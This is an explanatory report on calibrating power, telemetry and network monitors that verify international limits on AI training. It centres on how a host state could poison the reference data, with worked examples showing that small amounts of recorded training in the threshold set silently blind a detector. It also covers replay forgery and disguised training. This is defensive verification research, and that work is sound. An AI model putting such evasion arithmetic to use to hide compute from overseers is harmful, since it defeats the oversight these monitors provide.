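# Calibrating AI compute monitors when the inspected state supplies the baseline data

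## What a baseline is and how the inspected state can corrupt it

An AI compute monitor, usually a sensor with software, measures what the chips in a data centre are doing and raises an alarm when the measurements suggest work that an agreement forbids. Researchers have proposed such monitors for agreements between states that do not trust each other. The *verifier* is the inspecting party, which may be a rival state or an international body. The *host* is the inspected state and whoever operates the facility for it. Many of the proposed monitors need a *baseline*, a model of normal activity at the facility. The verifier builds it from *reference data*, which are recordings of permitted work made while the host runs the machines. A host that plans to cheat later can therefore shape what the monitor will treat as normal.

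### Why an agreement might permit inference and restrict training

In training, chips process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference, or serving, is the use of a finished model to answer requests. An agreement meant to hold back more capable models would restrict training, because most new capability comes from it. Inference is harder to give up. Switching off every chip would be trivial to verify, but Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that by the time of an agreement, AI systems could be producing a great deal of economic value or supporting critical services.

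*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models. The ban would cover a run the size of the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Chip monitoring would start by determining whether chips are running existing models or training new ones.

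A stricter variant forbids all training on monitored chips. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) contrasts this approach with training verification, which checks that a run stays within agreed limits. Training verification is arguably harder to build but would let some training continue. Under either approach, the limit on training is a proxy for danger, and it may be a temporary one, since Scher and Thiergart expect substantial risk to come eventually from what people do with models after the main training run.

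### What a verifier can measure without reading code

Reading a chip's code would be the surest way to learn what the chip is doing. States will resist this because the code can expose a model's weights and design, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. The proposals therefore rely on physical traces instead.

Training and inference load a chip differently. In a training step, a forward pass produces the model's outputs, a backward pass works out how each weight should change, and an update changes the weights. Inference has only the forward pass. For a language model, it has two stages. In *prefill*, the model reads the prompt, and arithmetic speed is the limit. In *decode*, the model generates text piece by piece, and memory speed is the limit.

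Power is the most direct signal, since every operation uses energy. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and took ten million readings a second. Training stood out mainly because the update produces a short, deep dip in power. A meter on the building's supply takes readings far less often and measures all the chips together, but a large training run should still be visible there. Its chips compute in step and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the whole site's power rises and falls with them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) could follow that rhythm in simulated traces with a meter taking two readings a second. The rhythm does not prove training, because other loads with a similar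 cycle trigger the same detector.

Chips also produce telemetry about their own activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters that Nvidia chips supply without slowing the work: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out over the link to the rest of the server.

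Monitors can also use traffic between chips. Chips that train a model together have to share gradients, the computed corrections to the weights, whereas separate groups of chips that only serve a model need to exchange little more than text. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps that intercept this traffic for confidential analysis. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related check at the edge of the data centre. The verifier stores a hash (a short digital fingerprint) and a time stamp for everything that enters or leaves, and the host must later show that its declared workloads match the record. This method tests the host's declaration directly and relies much less on a statistical baseline.

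### Two kinds of monitor

A *workload* is a kind of computing job: training, serving or idling. A *workload classifier* is trained on labelled examples of permitted and prohibited workloads, then sorts new measurements into one or the other. In the two measurement studies on real chips, Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier reached 97% accuracy on models not in its examples, and Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98.2% across nine types of chip. A verifier can produce the examples on its own hardware, without involving the host. However, a classifier covers only the disguises someone thought of. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 43% of training under the hardest disguise missing from its examples. Gargiulo and Kulp's detected 48–88% in the equivalent test, and adding a rule that checks for the update itself restored detection to at least 98%.

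An *anomaly detector* instead learns only from permitted work and flags whatever differs from it, so nobody has to anticipate how a host might disguise prohibited training. Scher and Thiergart sketched a version for treaties in which an inspector reviews the host's code while measuring the chips, keeps the measurements as a signature of approved activity, and afterwards needs only measurements. Kimpson (2026) built and tested an anomaly detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. To evade such a detector, hidden training has to look like the particular work the host has declared, which is a much stricter requirement than not looking like training in general.

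That narrowness also makes the detector depend on the host. "Normal" here means the host's particular models, serving software, chips and load. Data recorded elsewhere may differ in any of these, and the verifier would then get alarms on permitted work or have to loosen the monitor until they stopped. Other sources of data exist and have their own drawbacks, but none matches the host's permitted work as closely as data recorded from that work.

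A classifier's alarm means that the work looks like training, while an anomaly detector's alarm means only that the work is not what the state declared. When Kimpson ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the anomaly detector was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which opens an investigation that may find an innocent error or a necessary change of plan.

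### Calibration, in order

Calibration begins when the host lists the workloads it runs, which the agreement permits. These are called the *declared work*. The verifier then attaches its sensor and records each workload in turn. Kimpson cut such recordings into five-second windows and reduced each window to 25 numbers describing the pattern of the current rather than its size.

In the next step, fitting, the monitor learns what normal activity looks like from part of the reference data, called the *fit set*. Kimpson used an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each window from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate and get a high score.

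The verifier must decide how high a score has to be before the monitor flags it. To set this threshold, the verifier holds back a separate *threshold set* of permitted work, because a model tends to score its own training data as unusually normal. The verifier then chooses a tolerable *false-alarm rate*, α, which is how often the monitor flags permitted work. Kimpson's threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in the threshold set, so with α at 5%, one window in twenty from that set scores above it. Raising α helps the monitor catch more violations but gives inspectors more false alarms to investigate.

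Monitoring can then start. A single flagged window need not raise the alarm. Kimpson's rule raises it when three of five consecutive windows are flagged, and ends it after five unflagged ones. The last step is updating the baseline, since no data centre runs the same models for years. Scher and Thiergart propose that the inspector return to review the code whenever the common workloads change significantly or the readings deviate from the signature.

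### Who controls what

The host controls nearly everything inside the machine. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the workload, the values the chips multiply, the number formats, the clock speeds and the idle states. During calibration, the host also decides when each job runs, which workloads it declares and how broadly it describes them. Unless inspectors can establish otherwise, it also controls what is actually running while they record. Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary with the resources of a state.

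In the other case, the verifier owns the sensor. The usual assumption is that the sensor sits outside the chip, that a seal or enclosure protects it, and that its readings differ from the truth only by noise. Telemetry cannot meet that assumption today, because software under the host's control reads the counters. Rahman and Tajdari say that applying their result to a host that owns its hardware requires chips that stop the host from altering the counters or feeding in invented ones.

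This division of control separates three attacks that are easy to confuse. In a *forgery*, the readings are false. Gargiulo and Kulp describe the simplest case, where a host replays telemetry from an authorised job while running a hidden one. No improvement to the classifier can catch this, so the remedy is a better-protected sensor. In *evasion*, the readings are true and the monitor is sound, but the host disguises the activity after the monitor is fixed. The four disguise strategies Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by between 28% and 69%, depending on the strategy and the model.

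*Poisoning* is the corruption of the data from which a monitor learns. A monitor that learns from poisoned data will fail even if its sensor is perfect and its seal is intact, because the sensor has accurately recorded the wrong activity. Poisoning may also be easier for the host over time, because if the baseline already includes ordinary training, the host doesn't have to disguise later training or slow it down.

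### Four points of corruption

The host can interfere with calibration at four points: the fit set, the threshold set, the energy use that the verifier accepts for permitted work, and later updates to the baseline. An invented example with a single measured quantity can show how each works.

Suppose a monitor reads the average power of one machine every five minutes. Permitted serving gives readings spread evenly between 480 and 520 watts, and prohibited training always gives 560. The fit set has 100 readings, and the monitor uses only their average, 500 watts. A reading's score is its distance from that average. The threshold set has another 100 readings, and the verifier takes their 95th lowest score as the threshold, so that about 5% of permitted readings will score above it.

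| Reference data | Learned average | Threshold | Score of training | Training flagged? | Permitted readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 500 W | about 19 W | 60 W | yes | 5% |
| 40 of 100 fit readings are training | 524 W | about 42 W | 36 W | no | 5% |
| 6 of 100 threshold readings are training | 500 W | 60 W | 60 W | no | none |

If the fit set includes readings from training, they move the average closer to them, which makes training look ordinary. Permitted readings then lie further from the average, but the threshold widens to accommodate them, so the false-alarm rate doesn't change. Corrupting the threshold set takes far fewer readings. The rule allows five high scores in a hundred, so a sixth raises the threshold to the level of training. The inspectors would then see fewer false alarms and might well take that as a good sign.

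The *contamination share*, the fraction of reference data that is prohibited or deliberately shaped work, is 40% in one case and 6% in the other. Both figures come from the toy example and depend on its crude baseline. The effect had the same direction in a real detector. When Kimpson added training to each part of that detector's reference data in turn, the detector began to miss hidden training and raised no extra alarms on declared work.

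The accepted figure for energy per operation is used in a different check, which compares the electricity used with the amount of work declared. The verifier multiplies the declared operations by this figure, adds an allowance for overhead such as idle power and cooling, and objects only if the meter reads higher than the total. Honest runs vary in energy per operation, so the verifier has to allow for the highest honest value. A host that gets a high figure accepted and then runs efficiently can use the difference for undeclared work. If the verifier accepts 520 watts for a declared job that the machine can do on 480, the host can use the spare 40 watts, or 0.96 kilowatt-hours a day, without exceeding the accepted total.

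Even if the first baseline is accurate, the state can corrupt it through later updates. If the verifier recalibrates every month and checks only that the new average is within 19 watts of the previous one, the state could raise the average by 15 watts each month and pass every check. After four months, the baseline would have moved from 500 to 560 watts, the level expected during training. Innocent changes look much the same from outside, because a new model or heavier demand can also shift a facility's power use.

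### Where such agreements stand

As of early December 2026, no agreement in force between states limits AI training or lets one state meter another's data centres. The nearest official steps are about communication. In September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026), alongside a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits whose next exchange was due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In late November, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

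Official interest in verification goes back at least to 2025, when the United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* listed the size and speed of training and inference computing among the claims a verifier might check. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), the newest proposal with authors from both countries, Shih, Song and colleagues call for more research, testing and contact with public authorities before anyone settles on practical arrangements.

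Pil projects are privately run. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that uses network taps and recomputes declared work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a similar design for rival states that is quick to retrofit to existing data centres. Each side would recompute the work on chips it trusts, and the two would compare results.

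The direct evidence on corrupted baselines is even thinner and comes mainly from Kimpson's experiment. It used 23.4 hours of current measurements from a single H200 running a model of 168 million parameters, far smaller than the systems a treaty would cover. The corrupting data came from Kimpson's own training runs, not from an adversary trying to defeat the monitor. Gargiulo and Kulp also measured one H200. Rahman and Tajdari measured up to eight chips in one server, and the study of facility-level power relied entirely on simulation.

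## What corrupted reference data does to a detector

Kimpson first confirmed that an anomaly detector catches hidden training when its reference data are sound, then corrupted those data in stages to see how it fails. The damage depends heavily on which set is corrupted. Adding 90 seconds of training to the threshold set was enough to hide one disguised training run completely, while the same run stayed partly visible until training made up about 60% of the fit set.

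### The recordings

Kimpson's recordings from one H200 cover 62 runs and total 23.4 hours. The current probe took about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling.

The prohibited work was training. Its undisguised forms were *full fine-tuning*, which continues training an existing model and adjusts all its weights, and *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. Kimpson also disguised training in five ways. In time-sharing, the chip alternated between training and serving. In co-location, training ran as a second process alongside serving and used the leftover capacity. The other three disguises changed the timing of the training steps or lowered the chip's power limit.

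In one co-location run, which Kimpson calls the *unthrottled run*, neither process ever paused, so the chip's driver divided the time between them, with a target of half for training. This run matters more than the others because, of all the hidden training, it looked most like declared work.

The fit set contained 680 five-second windows: 340 of decode, 170 of prefill and 170 of idle. The threshold set came from a different day and contained 340 windows, half decode and half idle, with no prefill.

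### How the isolation forest scores a window

Kimpson's detector was scikit-learn's widely available *IsolationForest*, with 500 trees. To build each tree, the algorithm draws 256 windows at random from the fit set. It picks one of the 25 features at random and cuts the windows into two groups at a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample. It repeats this within each group until it has separated the windows or reached a limit of eight successive cuts.

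The detector runs each new window through the finished trees and averages the number of cuts it passes. If several of the original windows were still together where it ends up, the algorithm adds an estimate of the cuts needed to separate them. The score is then

s = 2^(−h/c),

where h is the average number of cuts and c is the number to expect in a tree of that size, about 10.2 for 256 windows. A window that takes exactly the expected number scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the number of cuts falls towards zero.

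With sound reference data and a false-alarm rate α of 5%, the threshold was 0.629, or about 6.9 cuts by the formula. Training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71, or roughly 6.1 down to 5.1 cuts. Even the highest-scoring of this work was fewer than two cuts from the threshold, which helps explain why modest corruption could have such a large effect.

### Results with sound data

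In the main test, Kimpson embedded 192 episodes of time-shared training in declared serving, each lasting between 5.1 seconds and four minutes. The recording cut four of them short. The monitor detected all the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds between the first training step and the alarm. The alarm could come before a full window of training had passed because consecutive windows overlapped and started one second apart. An alarm was already on at the start of 47 episodes, which Kimpson counted as detections only where the monitor had flagged at most a fifth of the windows in the gaps between episodes.

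The detector did equally well on the other disguises. It flagged every co-location window and at least 99.9% of the windows in each remaining group, without having been trained on any of them.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This somewhat overstates its performance, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. Decode took up only 28 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, but such a short test is compatible with as many as 6.3 false alarms an hour. The test day included no prefill.

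The choice of α hardly mattered while the data were sound. The monitor caught all 188 episodes at every setting from 1% to 10%.

### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson then altered the reference data and sorted the outcomes by what the verifier would notice. In a *loud failure*, the monitor raises alarms on permitted work, so the verifier can tell that something is wrong. In a *silent failure*, the monitor misses prohibited work and raises no alarm on permitted work.

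| Reference data | Training | Permitted work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Decode only, in both sets | All co-location windows flagged | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Decode in the fit set; decode and idle in the threshold set | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
| Complete, plus 18 training windows in the threshold set | None of the unthrottled run flagged | Flagged less than before | Silent |
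| Complete, plus 50 training windows in the fit set | No full fine-tuning flagged, all LoRA flagged | No sign of extra alarms | Silent |

### When a permitted workload is missing

The decode-only case can arise without bad faith, for example if a host declares decode, prefill and idle but the inspectors record only decode. Idle and prefill load the chip so differently from decode that the detector flagged every window of both.

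A count of alarms would understate this failure, because each alarm lasted so long that the monitor raised only four on idle. A verifier has to look at the time spent in alarm to see the problem. The monitor was reacting to hidden training, but an inspector could have learned nothing from it because 164 of the 188 training episodes began with an alarm already sounding.

Adding idle time to the data used to set the threshold, without refitting the detector, makes matters worse. Inspectors might do this to stop alarms on idle chips. Kimpson tested it with a threshold set that was half idle time. The detector still scored idle windows high because it had not been fitted to them. The rule allows only 5% of the whole set to score above the threshold, so the threshold had to rise from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of about nine-tenths of the idle windows.

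At a threshold of 0.786, the monitor flags only windows that separate within about 3.6 cuts. No co-location window did, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. Like the sound monitor, it raised no alarms on decode. The higher threshold also stopped it from flagging prefill, which neither reference set contained, so the verifier lost the alarms that would have revealed this gap in the reference data.

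Much less than half the set would have been enough. With 170 windows of decode, nine windows of an unfamiliar workload (45 seconds of recording) exceed the 5% allowance. A verifier can avoid this problem by checking that every workload in the threshold set is also in the fit set. Testing the monitor on known training would also have exposed the fault, since the monitor flagged only 0.17% of it.

### Training in the threshold set

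Training affects the threshold set in the same way as unfamiliar idle time, and a short calculation shows how little of it suffices.

Suppose the threshold set contains n windows of permitted work and k windows of training, and that training scores higher than permitted work. This is nearly true of Kimpson's detector, where the two overlap only at the first window of each decode run. The verifier's rule puts the threshold at the point where a fraction α of all n + k windows score higher. As long as training makes up less than that fraction, some permitted windows still lie above the threshold, which rises but stays among the permitted scores. Once

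k/(n + k) = α,

training uses up the entire allowance. The threshold has then passed all the permitted windows and reached the training scores. Solving for k gives

k = αn/(1 − α).

For Kimpson's 340 clean windows, about 28 minutes of recording, the results are:

| False-alarm rate α | αn/(1 − α) | Whole windows of training | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4 | 4 | 20 seconds |
| 5% | 17.9 | 18 | 90 seconds |
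| 10% | 37.8 | 38 | 190 seconds |

The measurements agree. When Kimpson added windows of undisguised training to the threshold set, detection of the unthrottled run fell to zero at 4, 18 and 38 windows respectively.

Recording for longer does not make the threshold more robust in relative terms, because the contamination share required is always α. Ten hours of clean five-second windows would raise the amount of training needed at α = 5% to 379 windows, or about 32 minutes, which is still 5% of the recording. Lowering the false-alarm rate α from 5% to 1% to spare inspectors makes the problem worse, because it cuts the training needed from 90 seconds to 20.

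At 18 windows, the threshold sits at the lower edge of the scores for undisguised training. The unthrottled run scores below that edge because its windows mix training with serving, so the monitor misses it entirely. The monitor still flags more than 99% of undisguised training, so a verifier who checked it with such a run would conclude that it worked.

Hiding undisguised training as well requires more training windows in the reference set. Once the threshold falls among the training scores, the monitor still flags about α(n + k)/k of similar training, where k is the number of training windows in the set and n is the number of other windows. With n = 340 and α = 5%, it flags about half of similar training when k = 38 and a tenth when k = 340, at which point training makes up half the set.

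A verifier cannot tell from a low false-alarm rate alone whether the reference data has been corrupted. When corruption raises the threshold, the monitor flags less permitted work than α predicts, but this can also happen with uncorrupted data. Kimpson's uncorrupted monitor flagged only 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows on the test day, against a nominal 5%, because the idle recording in the threshold set happened to score unusually high.

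### Training in the fit set

Corrupting the fit set changes the scores but not the threshold rule. Kimpson added randomly chosen windows of undisguised training to the 680 clean windows in the fit set, then recalculated the threshold from an uncorrupted threshold set. With 50 windows added (about four minutes of training, or 7% of the enlarged set), the monitor flagged no part of a full fine-tuning run that was not in the fit set.

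The way the trees work suggests why. At 7%, each tree's sample of 256 includes about 18 training windows on average. A new training window used to land in a nearly empty region, where five or six cuts isolated it. Now it lands among similar windows, and the algorithm has to count the further cuts needed to separate them. A group of five windows adds more than two cuts, which is enough to put even the most unusual training above the old threshold of 6.9. This estimate is rough because the added windows also change where the cuts fall and move the threshold a little.

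Even with the same 50 windows added, the monitor still flagged all of the LoRA training. Gargiulo and Kulp observe that LoRA updates only a small fraction of a model's weights and so leaves a shorter trace of the update. LoRA windows may have too little in common with full fine-tuning windows to be hidden by them. Kimpson did not add the two kinds of training separately, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

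The unthrottled run was even harder to hide. With 500 training windows in the fit set, 42% of the set, the monitor still flagged a median of 35% of the run across 20 random draws. The median fell to zero at 1,000 windows, or about 83 minutes of training, whereas 90 seconds had been enough in the threshold set.

This difference follows from what each set controls. The threshold applies to all work, so raising it hides everything that scores below the new level. Training runs in the fit set mainly lower the scores of work that resembles them. The unthrottled run mixed training and serving, so examples of training alone gave it few close neighbours. Protecting the threshold set is therefore more urgent for a verifier with limited time to supervise recordings. When the fit set may be corrupted, an alarm on one kind of training is poor evidence that the monitor would catch another.

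Kimpson also classes this failure as silent, but on weaker evidence. The detector flagged 0.6% of the declared windows in the fit set when that set was clean, and none at the highest level of contamination. But low rates are expected on windows used to fit the detector, and Kimpson did not test the corrupted detectors on new permitted work.

### The same test on other detectors

The 7% figure does not apply to all isolation forests, or to anomaly detectors in general. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, corrupted the data used to fit 11 detectors that watch for attacks on a water-treatment plant. They added recordings of attacks amounting to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean data, but kept the data for setting the threshold clean. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with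 the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1.

Their isolation forest's score did not fall at any level of corruption, but it was only 0.73 on clean data, where the detector missed 42% of attacks. Three detectors that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours scored 0.85 to 0.88 on clean data and fell to between 0.31 and 0.40 when the researchers added 1% of randomly chosen attack data. The best detector on clean data, a neural network that processes sequences, fell from 0.88 to 0.44 with the same addition.

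There are several possible explanations for why an isolation forest still worked at 10% corruption here when Kimpson's failed completely on full fine-tuning at 7%, and neither experiment separates them. Both forests drew 256 samples per tree, so the amount of corruption in each tree was similar, but the kind of corruption may matter more. Attack data drawn at random from many different incidents can scatter widely, while training repeats the same step and should produce windows that cluster. The threshold rules also differed. Ozbek and colleagues chose each threshold using labelled examples of attacks, whereas Kimpson's verifier had only examples of permitted work. Finally, an F1 score covers all attacks together, so it could stay level even if a detector began to miss one particular kind.

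A verifier could choose a detector that tolerates corrupted reference data, but in the water-treatment tests the detectors that did best on clean data were often among the most fragile. A better detector would not protect the threshold set either, because the formula for k is not specific to isolation forests or electric current. It applies to any monitor whose threshold is a quantile of recorded scores, provided that prohibited work scores higher than permitted work.

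### How far the measurements carry

Kimpson's figures do not establish the least corruption that would work, because no adversary chose the added windows and the disguised runs did not adapt to the detector. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that can run any code to imitate permitted activity, and such a state might need less. Kimpson describes the tests with corrupted data as exploratory.

These results also rest on little data. The unthrottled run is a single recording of about 14 minutes, and it is the only hidden training Kimpson scored after adding training to the reference data. The 188 episodes were not used in those tests. The threshold came from one decode recording and one idle recording, each about 14 minutes long. When Kimpson resampled those two recordings, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641, below the unthrottled run's lowest score of 0.658. The equipment had no filter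 to remove signals too fast for its sampling rate, and in idle recordings the resulting distortion could have been up to 13 times as strong as the genuine signal. Because the idle recording helped set the threshold, different equipment might have given a different margin.

The declared work was also much simpler than a real facility's. One small model running three workloads produces a narrow range of normal activity. A host serving many models under changing demand would have to declare far more, and Kimpson did not test how the reference data, or their vulnerability to corruption, would grow with the number of declared workloads.

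Kimpson and colleagues simulated a detector for facility-level power that has no fitting data to corrupt. It still needs a threshold, which they set for a false-alarm rate of 1% on five-minute stretches. If a verifier set that threshold from a one-day recording of permitted work, or 288 stretches, then by the formula, three stretches (15 minutes) of training in the recording would be enough to raise the threshold to the level of the training scores.

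## Choosing where the reference data come from

A host can hide a whole training run by including ninety seconds of training in the threshold set, which it can do because it operates the chips that the verifier records. The verifier could avoid this by taking its reference data from somewhere the host does not control, but it would then need to know how well those data apply to the host's machines.

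### Five possible sources

The verifier can accept archives from the host, send inspectors to record on the host's chips, record on its own chips, use published third-party datasets, or calculate what permitted work should look like.

| Source | Who could corrupt it | What it misses about the facility | Cost | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's archives | The host, freely | Whatever the host leaves out | Very low | Detailed traces of real work |
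| Inspectors' recordings on the host's chips | The host, by running something other than the declared work | Work and conditions outside the visit | Inspectors on site, again after each major change | Code, and perhaps models, during the visit |
| Recordings on the verifier's chips | The chip's maker, through hidden functions; the host, through the code it supplies | The host's cooling, load and individual machines | A secured cluster | Code and models, inside the cluster |
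| Public datasets | Publishers and contributors | The host's own models, software and chips | Almost none | None of the host's |
| Physical models and simulation | Whoever supplies the inputs | Anything outside the model | Low for general limits, very high for detailed emulation | None for general limits; design details for a particular workload |

An archive could cover months of real demand. But the host chooses what goes into it, and a protected sensor would only partly help, because the host would still label the readings even if the readings themselves were true. Archives can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical traces to recover the structure and weights of neural networks and to reconstruct users' text. A state might therefore refuse to let detailed recordings leave the building. For power measurements, Baker and colleagues suggest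 copying the practice of nuclear inspectors, who read instrument logs on site while the facility's owner supervises.

Public data avoid that difficulty. Gargiulo and Kulp released all 1,610 of their five-second recordings, and Kimpson released the H200 measurements. When reusing the Gargiulo and Kulp recordings, Kimpson first fixed the version and checked a hash of every file. This guards against later tampering, but not against a contributor who recorded the wrong thing.

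The host can download public data too, build the same monitor and practise evading it. Rahman and Tajdari tested a similar situation by letting the evader examine a finished classifier. The resulting tactics escaped detection up to 94% of the time, until the researchers added examples of them to the classifier's training data.

Setting a general limit by calculation requires no recordings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a simple version in which experts write the rules by hand, using features such as the number of chips, a steady peak rate of work and the pattern of communication between chips.

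Scher and Thiergart work through a more exact case, estimating how much data a group of 128 chips must exchange with other groups to train or serve Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Ordinary training would move about 131 gigabytes of gradients a second in each direction, while serving text would need about 85 kilobytes a second. Techniques for spreading training across distant machines might cut the training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes a second, which is still about 150 times what serving needs. They suggest capping the connection at 125 kilobytes a second.

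A verifier could use the same figure as an alarm threshold for a network tap. The host could not raise it by training during a recording, because it comes from the sizes of the model and the text. The threshold could still become outdated as distributed training improves, and permitted work with images or video might exceed it.

Predicting the full signature of one workload is much harder. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip's power depends on the number format, memory traffic, clock speed, cooling and leakage current. They also note that Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day while training Llama 3. Emulating the chip in software would capture more of these effects, but one expert they interviewed estimated that it would take around 10,000 times as much computation. At that rate, emulating a single five-second window would use about 14 hours of ordinary chip time.

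### At the host's site or on the verifier's chips

Researchers disagree mainly about recordings. Scher and Thiergart compare two ways of making them. In what they call the default approach, one country trains a classifier at home, on its own chips and with labelled examples of many workloads, then uses it to monitor another country.

They see two weaknesses in this. One is the mismatch with the other country's models, software and chips; the chips may even be of its own design. The other is that training may be easy to disguise. In their illustration, training uses 40% of a chip's arithmetic capacity and inference uses 20%. A host could slow its training to 20%, though the run would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips. A state that badly wanted the result might well accept that.

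Scher and Thiergart propose instead that inspectors record the signature at the host's site while they have temporary access to the code. This removes the mismatch, and to fool the monitor the host would have to imitate a more specific signature.

The drawback is that inspectors would have access to code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a period, with limited contact with their home country. If AI is advancing quickly, the secrets they learn could be obsolete within months or a couple of years. The host could also withhold its sensitive data and let inspectors record a model working on harmless questions, since the model should load a chip in much the same way whether the questions are about sports or cybersecurity.

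Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier record signatures on its own hardware. The host declares its workloads, and the verifier checks the declarations by other means, such as re-running random pieces of the work. The verifier then adds up the hours in which the host's chips show the expected signatures and compares the total with the hours in which the chips were active. The verifier learns which signature to expect by running the same workload on similar chips in a *trusted cluster*. It supplies and secures these machines, and the host controls what information can leave them.

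Using a cluster that the host does not operate fits the wider purpose of Baker and colleagues' off-chip monitoring, which is meant to work even if the host's chips are untrustworthy. The host cannot start a hidden training job on such a cluster. The cluster could also do the re-runs, so its cost would not be for signatures alone. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier could copy a single group of connected chips instead of the whole facility.

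However, the arrangement is less independent than it looks. If the verifier buys the same kind of chip as the host, the chip may contain a backdoor (a hidden function planted by its maker or a state) that could make it behave differently in the cluster than at the facility. The host also supplies the code, and wasteful code would produce a misleading signature on any machine.

Baker and colleagues propose several checks. The host could convert its code to run on a different kind of chip that the verifier trusts, so the verifier can compare the results. The verifier could model the chip's expected behaviour and look for signatures the work does not explain, or emulate very small pieces of that work. The verifier could also surround the suspect chips with processors and network parts from suppliers it trusts.

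Both proposals rely on signatures of specific permitted work and require the host to reveal its code to a person or a machine, but they leave different things uncertain. At the host's site, the chips are certainly the right ones, but Scher and Thiergart concede that inspectors may struggle to be confident that the code they reviewed is the code that ran. In a trusted cluster, the verifier knows what it ran but has to assume that the signature will also apply to the host's machines. The cluster may also take longer to arrange. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to six years for a data centre that both sides trust, and less than two for signatures recorded on site.

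### Transfer between chips and between models

The choice therefore depends largely on how well a monitor fitted on one machine works on another. No published test has measured this for an anomaly detector with an external sensor. Kimpson found no earlier study of such a detector, and Kimpson's own study used a single chip. The available figures are for workload classifiers.

Rahman and Tajdari got very good results on new hardware when they fitted a classifier to eight of their nine types of Nvidia chip, which span four generations, and tested it on the ninth. They left out each type in turn, and accuracy was 100% for eight of them and at least 99.4% for the other, the B200. Classifiers fitted to only one type did less well. Those fitted to one data-centre chip and tested on another still scored above 90%, but those fitted to a consumer chip often scored below 50% on a data-centre chip,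 which is worse than random guessing. A verifier who owns several kinds of data-centre chip is therefore in a much better position than one who owns only a consumer chip.

These tests varied the chip more than the workload. Many of the programs ran on several types of chip, so the classifier had often been trained on a program before it was tested on that program on new hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari withheld a workload instead of a chip, average accuracy was 97.6%. None of these workloads was disguised, and all the chips came from one manufacturer, so the results provide little evidence of how well the classifier would work on a host with chips of its own design.

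High accuracy can also hide many false alarms. Across all nine chip types, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of windows in which no training was taking place. Without a rule requiring several flags in a row, checking a new 30-second window every 30 seconds would produce a false alarm about every 16 minutes on each chip.

Gargiulo and Kulp kept the chip the same and varied the models, using 17 with between 4 and 21 billion parameters. Their classifier was 97% accurate on undisguised work from models that were new to it. They then tested it on disguised training when either the model or the disguise was new to the classifier. The hardest disguise to detect was *diluted LoRA*, which mixes occasional small updates into a long run of inference. The classifier detected 86–100% of it when the model was new, but only 48–88% when the disguise was new. It detected at least 99% of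 the other three disguises in both cases.

This evidence suggests that a verifier's own examples can work fairly well for new chips and new models, and that new disguises are the larger worry. It has an important gap, however, because all of Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings resemble prefill, in which the model reads a batch of text and generates nothing. They contain no decode, which was half of the declared work in Kimpson's fit set.

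### Classifiers fitted to other recordings

Kimpson used Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings to test what happens when a verifier relies on someone else's data. Kimpson trained two random forests, which are classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. The first learned from the ordinary recordings alone, and the second from both the ordinary and the disguised ones. Kimpson then applied both classifiers to measurements from Kimpson's own runs.

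| Kimpson's recordings | Flagged by the forest fitted to ordinary recordings | Flagged by the forest that also had disguised recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Decode (permitted) | 0% | 0% |
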